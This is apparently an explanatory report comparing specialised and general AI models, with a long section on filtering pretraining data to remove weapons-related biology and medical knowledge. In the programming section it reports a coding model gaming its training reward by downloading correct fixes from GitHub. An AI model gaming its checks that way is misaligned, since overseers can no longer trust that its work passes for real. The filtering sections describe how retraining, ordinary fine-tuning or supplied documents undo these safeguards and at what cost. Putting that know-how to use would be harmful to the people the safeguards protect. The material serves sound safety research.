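Most scores also count every mistake equally. In the wound study, a model lost one mark for choosing a less suitable dressing and the same for recommending unnecessary surgery. In several cases of poor blood supply, MedGemma recommended cutting away dead tissue before restoring the circulation, which Xue and colleagues regard as a serious clinical error. Overconfidence of the kind Keng and Sun measured adds to the danger, because doctors are less likely to check an answer a model gives with high confidence.

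Warner and colleagues say that good benchmark results are not the same as clinical competence, and that their own tests only partly cover safety and fairness. Xue and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is reliable enough to work without a doctor, since even ChatGPT got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. They propose testing whether doctors assess wounds faster and more accurately with a model's help. A medical model with a lower exam score could do well in such a trial if doctors could spot its mistakes more easily.

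## Models for programming and the natural sciences

Programs are text, as most medical material is, and the largest developers now sell general models for programming instead of the specialised ones they once sold. But the data that describe proteins, weather and animal calls are not ordinary text, and specialised models still do work in these areas that a general language model can't do alone.

### From Codex to GPT-4

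In 2021 OpenAI trained its GPT language models further on 159 gigabytes of Python programs and called the result Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on 164 short programming problems and checked each answer by running it. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

Two open specialist models followed in 2023. StarCoder, from the research collaboration BigCode, had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about a trillion tokens of code. It solved 33.6 percent of the same problems. Meta built Code Llama by training its general model Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and the best version at its release solved about 54 percent. But OpenAI had already reported 67 percent for GPT-4, a general model. GPT-4 probably also had a far larger training budget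 than either specialist, so its lead, like its win over BloombergGPT, is weak evidence about whether breadth helps.

### What coding products run on in 2026

OpenAI now uses the name Codex for a coding agent that can run on different models. During 2025 it released a series of specialised models for the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes the December model as a version of the general GPT-5.2 "further optimized for agentic coding". The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was less specialised. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it combined the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It also matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations.

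OpenAI then merged the two lines. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 was the first of OpenAI's main reasoning models to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also used its later general models for coding. Its *Models* calls GPT-5.6 Sol the "flagship model for complex reasoning and coding". By September 2026, Codex users could choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

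Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI, kept using a truly specialised model for longer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company made one. Its researchers compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open general-purpose model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They continued pretraining it on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

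Cursor left Kimi, the base model, out of its first announcement, and users worked out the connection. The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) that a Cursor vice-president then said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model. For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor said its own training accounted for about 85 percent. A specialised model can evidently depend on another company's general model even when its own developer does most of the training.

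In July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. By then SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company had built "for more than software engineering". Cursor says it trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist but chose broader data for Grok 4.5, adding science tasks, research papers and other office work. The data also included trillions of tokens from people using Cursor. Cursor therefore used its private data to train a general model, although advocates of specialised models often treat such data as the specialist's best protection.

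Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 and plans more models of that size, so the specialist has become its smaller option. Programmers can also run specialists on their own hardware. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tests three that fit on a single high-end graphics chip: Qwen3-Coder-Next, Devstral-Small and GLM-4.7-Flash. Alibaba, which made Qwen3-Coder-Next, presents its top model, Qwen3.7-Max, as a generalist. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes it as equally capable of writing code and automating office work.

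### One base model, with and without coding training

The Qwen team ran an unusually clean comparison. It started Qwen3-Coder-Next from the same pretrained base as its general model, Qwen3-Next, then midtrained it on trillions more tokens, including about 600 billion from whole software projects. The team then trained four narrower experts, for web development, use inside coding programs, single questions and software engineering, and distilled them into one model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models, some of which appear below.

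| Test | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Short functions (EvalPlus) | 89.0 | 86.6 |
| Full-stack development, in English | 62.3 | 60.6 |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 66.6 | 63.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 69.6 | 83.1 |

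The coding model scored higher than the general model on six of the 11 coding tests, including those with the largest differences. On the other five, it trailed by about three points or less. The team didn't report the general model's results on long software-engineering tasks, which were the main purpose of the extra training, so the comparison may understate what that training achieved.

The coding model lost almost no general knowledge. The team had tried to preserve it by using mostly natural text and code in midtraining, with as little generated data as possible. The model also improved on all four mathematics competitions, which the team attributes to reasoning skills carrying over from code. But the midtraining data also included web pages chosen for their mathematics, which weakens that explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that training on working code without explanations lowered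 mathematics scores, so the mathematical text may explain much of the improvement.

Qwen3-Coder, an older specialist from 2025, has 480 billion parameters, and 70 percent of its 7.5 trillion pretraining tokens were code, according to *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*. The newer generalist, Qwen3-Next, has a sixth as many parameters, yet it scored higher on seven of the 11 coding tests. People who favour general models would predict this result, but it could equally reflect a better design or more computation.

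Judging by OpenAI's own figures, specialising a model for programming brings a small benefit. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 56.4 percent against 55.6 percent for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, and 64.0 against 62.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through typed commands. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its gain of 13 points over GPT-5.2-Codex was far larger than the gain from specialising, but it gained only 0.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

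### Specialists against the best general models

Cursor’s Composer 2.5 came close to the leading general models at a much lower price. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked the model third on its index of coding agents, with a score of 62 (*Cursor’s Composer 2.5*, 2026).

| Model and software | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 65 | $4.82 |
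| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 62 | $0.07 |

Each model ran inside its own developer's software, so the scores measure the model and software together. Composer 2.5 scored 14 points higher than Composer 2, and almost all of the gain came from one of the index's three tests.

Cursor got similar results on its own test, CursorBench, which uses tasks from real Cursor sessions. The general model it started from, Kimi K2.5, scored 31.9 percent. Cursor's training raised this to 52.2 percent in Composer 2 and 63.2 percent in Composer 2.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8 percent at 20 times the cost per task, and the best general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 72.9 percent at 33 times the cost. Cursor trains Composer in the same software that it uses for the test, which should help Composer. Cursor says it left Grok 4.5 out of the published comparison because an early copy of Cursor's code was accidentally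 included in Grok's training data.

Public tests also have faults. Cursor's researchers report that on two popular ones, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, a typical correct answer changes only 7 to 10 lines of code, compared with 181 on CursorBench. Models may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

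These results support the economic case for specialists more than the claim that they will be the best in their field. But their price advantage may not last. The standard version of Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the faster version, which is Cursor's default, costs six times as much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a fifth of Composer's standard price, and GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, less than the faster version of Composer. Token prices alone don't determine the cost of a finished task, because a weaker model may need more attempts.

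### Why general developers moved into programming

A computer can check a program by running it. This lets developers create huge amounts of training material without paying people to mark it. The Qwen team's method works roughly as follows:

1. Software collects a change that fixed a bug in a public project, and separates the faulty version, the fix and the tests.
2. An AI agent builds a working copy of the project, along with a script that has to fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one.
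3. The model tries to repair the faulty version, using the same tools as a programmer.
4. The script runs, and the model gets a reward if its repair passes.

The team also planted bugs in working programs, keeping a bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again. This produced about 800,000 tasks whose solutions can be checked automatically by running the tests. There is no comparable automatic check for medical advice.

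A model can pass the checks by cheating, since it learns whatever earns the reward. The Qwen team had removed the obvious traces of the correct fixes from its practice projects, but late in training the model began reconnecting the projects to GitHub, the website they came from, and downloading the fixes. Cutting off the internet would also have stopped legitimate work, such as installing software, so the team blocked any command that combined a link to a project with a tool for fetching it. It then inspected the model's work by hand and reported that the cheating had effectively stopped. Tests also miss qualities that programmers care about, such as readability, and Cursor adds separate rewards for some of these.

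Programming is also a large market for language models. The Indian Express reported that Cursor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion and that SpaceX planned to buy the company for $60 billion. Help Net Security reported that the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices. In a market this large, a developer of general-purpose models can recover the cost of creating millions of programming tasks.

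Coding skill is also useful outside software. An agent that can write and run programs can clean up a spreadsheet, analyse data from an experiment or fill in a form. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as a step towards "a single, general-purpose agent". A company that tries to build the best coding model therefore also develops many of the abilities a general-purpose model needs.

The same skill helps attackers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the first it had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. It solved 77.6 percent of the hacking challenges in one test, compared with 67.7 percent for GPT-5.2. OpenAI responded by passing some risky requests to GPT-5.2, the general-purpose model, as a safer fallback.

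### Proteins

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that attach to them. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in experiments. A user enters the sequence of a protein and the chemical formula of another molecule, such as a drug. The model starts with the atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step to predict where each one belongs.

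Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 combinations of a protein and a small molecule. It placed the small molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its measured position about 76 percent of the time. Vina, a standard program for this task, did so about 52 percent of the time, even though it was given the protein's measured structure. One of AlphaFold 3's known faults is that it sometimes predicts a neat shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape.

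A general language model can process a protein's sequence, which scientists write as a string of letters, and may be able to describe what similar proteins do. It could also write out coordinates for the protein's atoms as text, but these are unlikely to be accurate, because ordinary text contains very little from which a model could learn where the atoms belong.

Some specialised biology models work like language models. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot predicts the next token. Its developers left some viruses out of its training data.

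### Weather

Google DeepMind trained its weather model GenCast on about 40 years of global weather records. The records give quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, on a grid of roughly a million points covering the planet. GenCast uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to predict the state 12 hours later, and repeats this step until it reaches 15 days. It can repeat the whole forecast many times with small random differences, which shows forecasters how likely each outcome is.

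*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compares GenCast, a machine-learning model, with the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 percent of the 1,320 combinations of weather quantity, height and time ahead that were tested. It produced a 15-day forecast in about 8 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. GenCast still depends on conventional methods, because it learned from complete grids that physics-based software had produced from scattered measurements.

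The input would be too long for a language model. One state of the atmosphere contains more than 80 quantities at each of a million points, or over 80 million numbers. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* lists a maximum input of 500,000 tokens for that general model. Even at one token per number, a single state would be more than 160 times that length. A general model can still fetch a finished forecast and explain it, which is what most people want from it.

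### Animal sounds

NatureLM-audio, from a group that includes the Earth Species Project, answers written questions about recordings of animals. *NatureLM-audio* (2024) describes training data that pairs text with recordings of animal calls, human speech and music. The model's encoder turns a recording into numbers, which Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, processes to write an answer, such as the name of a species.

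The researchers report the best results to date on several tasks in their own benchmark, BEANS-Zero, including naming species absent from the model's training data. They added speech and music to the training data because labelled recordings of animals are scarce, and found that what the model learned from speech and music carried over to animal calls. This is evidence that a specialised model can benefit from data outside its field.

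A general model that takes only text can't do this task, but some general models now take sound. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), which introduces a newer version of NatureLM-audio, also describes Qwen3-Omni, a general model for text, images, audio and video, and Audio Flamingo Next, which covers speech, music and environmental sounds. The specialised model's advantage looks less secure here than in weather forecasting, since the developer of a general model that already processes sound would mainly need to train it on more animal recordings.

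### Scientific papers

Models that specialise in scientific writing have no such protection, because papers are mostly ordinary text. In 2022, Meta released one such model, Galactica, which it had trained on 48 million papers and other scientific sources. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days, following complaints that the model wrote convincing nonsense.

More recent specialist models look up information. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for this task, then criticises and revises the draft. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenScholar* that the system beat GPT-4o by 5 percent on the correctness of answers that draw on several papers. Without the search system, GPT-4o invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations.

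The search system accounts for much of this. Connecting GPT-4o to it raised GPT-4o's correctness by 12 percent. Experts preferred the combination's answers to those written by other experts 70 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the small specialised model. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current general models often search the web by default. The lasting advantage is probably a good collection of papers, which any model can use.

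General models are also starting to do scientific data analysis, much of which is programming. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench, a set of long genomics analyses, and used fewer tokens. Both are general models, so we can't tell from this comparison how a specialised model would have done.

### General models that use specialists as tools

A general model that can run AlphaFold doesn't need to match it at predicting protein structures. The general model writes a request in a fixed format, for example a protein sequence and a few settings. Ordinary software passes the request to the specialised model and returns the result, usually with a measure of confidence. The general model then uses the result to choose the next step. Both models work on the same problem, unlike in routing, where each request goes to one model or another.

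For example, *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to adapt existing nanobodies, which are small antibodies, to newer variants of the coronavirus. Several copies of GPT-4o took roles such as lead scientist, immunologist and critic, and discussed the problem in meetings, with broad guidance from a human researcher. The GPT-4o copies chose three specialised tools and wrote much of the code to run them. ESM, a language model for proteins, suggested mutations. A version of AlphaFold predicted how each mutated nanobody would attach to the virus, and Rosetta, a physics-based program, estimated how tightly it would bind.

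The process produced 92 designs, which the researchers had to make and test in a laboratory. Two of them bound better to recent variants and still bound well to the original virus. The general model contributed planning and programming, and the specialised models made predictions that it could not. The general model also could not independently check whether a confident prediction from AlphaFold was wrong.

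### Conditions that favour a specialist

These cases suggest three conditions that favour a specialist: unusual data, a fixed kind of output and a clear measure of success.

| Task | Data | Output | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Sequences and measured structures | Positions of atoms | Distance from the measured structure |
| Weather | Grids of numbers | Later grids | The weather that followed |
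| Animal sounds | Recordings | Species names and descriptions | Labels from experts |
| Programming | Text | Almost any program | Automatic tests |
| Medical advice | Mostly text | Open-ended | Often disputed |

Specialised models probably benefit most from training on unusual kinds of data. A general model trained only on text and images can't match them on tasks that require such data, however large it is. A fixed output also helps, because the developer can design the whole model around it. GenCast, for example, can use all its parameters for weather because it never needs to hold a conversation.

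A clear measure of success helps a specialist much less on its own, because it lets any developer train on the task, including one with a far larger budget, as happened in programming. Weather forecasting has an equally clear measure, but its data and output don't fit a language model. Google has the money and the data to train its general Gemini models on weather records, but it built GenCast as a separate model.

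The conditions that favour specialised models can change. Audio recordings stopped being unusual data once general models could process sound, and the same could happen to other scientific data if developers see enough demand. A model specialised in animal calls may keep its lead mainly because few customers would pay a large AI laboratory to overtake it.

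## What filtering does to a model's knowledge

Leaving a subject out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with some viruses, doesn't guarantee that the model will have no knowledge of it. To measure a filter's effect, researchers train models that differ only in the filter, then compare them on the removed subject and on everything else. Some also try to restore the missing knowledge. The tests use fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information.

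### Removing biology from a general model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several general-purpose models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered data, and the others trained on data that had been through a stronger or a weaker filter.

The stronger filter used only the keyword list, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter used the same list in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where the classifier restored documents that the list had flagged by mistake. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

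The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to cover knowledge related to biological weapons without including dangerous information. Raw scores on it are misleading because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent, while guessing among the four options should get 25. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options side by side.

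The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

This is a strong result for a filter that takes little compute, but there was limited knowledge for it to remove. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent on the original questions, which is slightly better than always picking the longest answer.

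The team also tried adding invented documents containing false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The documents made little difference to later retraining and often raised test scores. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models guess, and that separately written falsehoods didn't form a coherent belief.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

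Chen and colleagues first compared six ways to recognise documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest method searched for the names of dangerous things. The most unusual one used a language model trained on a lot of harmful text. If that model predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running such a large model over a whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team filtered the data with a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

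At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter reduced the model's lead over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, science, programming and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to show a clear effect.

The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The two teams' results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose a threshold that did not harm ordinary abilities. Chen and colleagues also covered four kinds of weapon, and their unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by more than that.

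### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a series of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered whole documents for some models and single tokens for others. Token filtering worked like this:

1. They took an existing model, Gemma 2, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns. About 600 of these patterns concerned medicine.
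2. They labelled a token as medical if it triggered at least two of the patterns strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that triggered at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
3. They trained a classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, because running Gemma over the whole collection would have been too expensive.
4. They trained the language models in one of two ways. With masking, a model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

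Rathi and Radford conclude from their work on the classifier that small models made for a task can beat larger general ones. ModernBERT-large, a general text model with 395 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.812 on web documents. They built a pair of models with 122 million parameters in total, one reading forwards and the other backwards, which scored 0.880. A larger version scored 0.894. More of the gain came from reading in both directions with a design suited to the task than from medical text, which contributed very little. When they made half of the pair's training text medical, the score on web documents fell to 0.877.

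### The 7,000-fold figure

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown. They measure each model's loss on medical papers, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. Then they estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss. If the filtered model used C₁ and the unfiltered one would need C₂, the slowdown is C₁/C₂.

For the largest model with token removal, the slowdown was more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could have predicted medical papers equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30.

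Each model was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold cut in computation therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. By this estimate, token removal left a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 22 million, while document filtering left a model of the same size about as good as an ordinary one with about 330 million.

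The figure sounds larger than the change in loss behind it, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05, an invented but plausible value, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19 percent higher.

The figure also seems to be partly an extrapolation. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so an unfiltered model that matched it with 1/7,000 of the computation would be smaller than any in the series. The ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the exact factor, since token filtering did better at every size.

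Document filters leave more medical content behind because medical words appear in most documents. Rathi and Radford's classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 percent of them. When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40 percent of training, the filter was about ten times less effective, so a developer who filters only the midtraining data should expect a much smaller benefit.

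### Answers from the filtered models

Loss is a somewhat unfair measure, because token filtering directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the United States licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the models were supposed to keep. Scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall.

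The models also wrote answers to health questions that people often search for, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded them. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, but the chart's caption gives a factor of 3 for relevance and coherence and up to 20 for correctness. In both, correctness fell most, and document filtering had a smaller effect.

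Filtering didn't necessarily stop the models from answering questions about the missing subject. One fluently listed cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. Such answers can be confident nonsense, so a developer would want the model to refuse instead.

Some researchers had worried that filtering would make it harder to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject, because the model might need to know a subject in order to recognise it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health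 questions.

Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for a trait such as rudeness, because insults use words that also appear in the harmless training text. Relying on familiarity also limits how precisely a developer can control the model. Models trained with token filtering were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to make one refuse questions about infectious disease but still answer questions about neurology.

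### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning takes less compute than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, and at first it can appear to work equally well. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder version of those questions.

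When the team trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the articles had nothing to do with the removed subject. The filtered models' scores on that subject didn't change. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard this way without noticing.

Rathi and Radford found a similar weakness in another unlearning method, RMU, which pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. RMU made the model about three times worse at predicting medical papers than token removal did, but most of that effect disappeared after a few steps of retraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing RMU, and undoing token masking took 3 times as much.

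Document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much as RMU in the same experiment. O'Brien and colleagues, who also used a document filter, report a more than tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards. Whether filtering is far more durable than unlearning therefore depends a lot on the filter, the unlearning method and the test. Filtering did better than unlearning in both studies, as one would expect if unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the model.

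Developers can also combine the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall protection by applying circuit breaking to filtered models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the suppression into pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them.

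At 1 billion parameters, their model needed about 20 times as much retraining as a document-filtered one to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered model with RMU applied needed only about 1.5 times as much. The suppressed model lost little general ability, but like the other filtered models, it got worse at biology questions.

### How much retraining restores the knowledge

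O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the models resisted relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Retraining can still affect a resistant model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say the same amount of text is enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run would cost less than $100 if suitable data are ready. They also tested filtering in models trained on protein sequences, where recovery was similarly cheap.

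The amount of text needed varies greatly between studies. The shares in the table are rough calculations from the published sizes, and the protein figure assumes six operations per parameter per token.

| Model and removed subject | Ability to restore | Retraining text | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, biology | Answering questions | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
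| 1 billion parameters, medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | About 1 billion tokens | 0.2–0.4% |

The second row comes from Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model, which caught up after training on about a novel's worth of text. Even their suppressed model needed only 2.1 million tokens. Knowledge probably returns more slowly than these numbers suggest, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and standard phrases, but it needs facts to answer exam questions.

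O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much, and that someone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. Creating the WMDP questions and their accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material could be much harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter removed.

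This argument is reasonable for information that is secret or scattered, but weaker for information in published papers, which somebody only has to collect. Filtering an open-weight model's training data should therefore stop a casual user who types in questions, but a group with relevant data and some experience training models could probably undo the effect. The amount of protection depends on how many of the people who want to cause harm belong to such a group.

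### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and a supplied abstract together.

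Critics of filtering think it is much less useful now that agents can search the web, find a removed paper and use it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to use such material or monitor what it does, and the critics say that if those safeguards work, the filter adds little. They also argue that a capable model can use general biology and chemistry to work out some of the missing information. Removing that general knowledge too would make the model much less useful to scientists.

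O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial reply. If the information is easy to find with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which most people couldn't do alone.

However, their test doesn't show that a filtered model could do that work either, because they designed the questions so that a person with no expertise could easily answer them from the abstract. Planning an experiment from many papers takes background knowledge that no single abstract provides, and a filtered model might lack it. Researchers could test this by giving filtered and unfiltered agents the same library and a long but harmless task in the removed subject.

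Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to do more of its reasoning in writing. An unfiltered model may answer a medical question at once, while a filtered one has to look up the terms and reason through them step by step. A separate program that checks for dangerous requests would have much more text to examine. This could make a company's monitoring more reliable, but it doesn't help once people run the model on their own computers without such a program.

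A company that keeps its model's weights private can also make use of the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering the filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a restricted library for approved scientists. Rathi and Radford propose a separate model for such users, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the removed text. Both approaches would require the company to decide which users to trust.

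The tool argument is therefore strongest against filtering in closed models, whose developers can monitor each request. Developers of open-weight models lose that option when they release the model. Filtering may help them less than it first appears to, but they have fewer alternatives.

### Evo 2 and other biology models

Evo 2's developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of genetic code, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also left out many viral proteins.

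Later tests suggest that retraining can weaken Evo 2's safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes, which improved some abilities that could be misused. But nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell from this result how much ability the filter removed or how much the retraining restored.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a wider set of tests for the same model, Evo 2. They measure what it can do before and after retraining, and examine its internal activity as well as its outputs. A filter would protect less than it seemed to if the model still represented useful information internally.

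Maiwald and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by training protein models on data with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions of other proteins almost unchanged. The unfiltered models also got better with size at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36 percent as much on this task, but 99 percent as much when the proteins weren't viral.

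The protection was uneven, however. On the mutation task, one family of viruses accounted for most of the drop in performance, and performance on some others hardly changed. Filtering could therefore look effective on average but fail for the viruses that matter most. Retraining the largest model until it predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered one cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The retraining also made the model slightly worse at other proteins, though that may not matter to someone interested only in viruses.

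These results weaken the case for narrow models as a safety policy. Specialised biology models are small and often open-weight, so outsiders can often retrain them with little compute. To restore the missing knowledge, an outsider only has to train the model on the part of biology that its developers left out.

### Models far larger than the ones tested

The most capable open-weight models are much larger than any in these experiments. Beam, from the American company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models.

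Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. As they grow, filtered models improve more slowly on the removed subject than unfiltered models do, because they have so little data on it to learn from.

But a filter also misses more text in a larger training collection. Suppose that 0.01 percent of the tokens are about the subject being removed and the filter catches 90 percent of them. A collection of 550 billion tokens would still contain 5.5 million tokens on the subject. A collection of 23.8 trillion would contain 238 million, which is close to the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the knowledge. The model might learn less from the missed text than from concentrated retraining, because the text would be spread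 thinly through other material.

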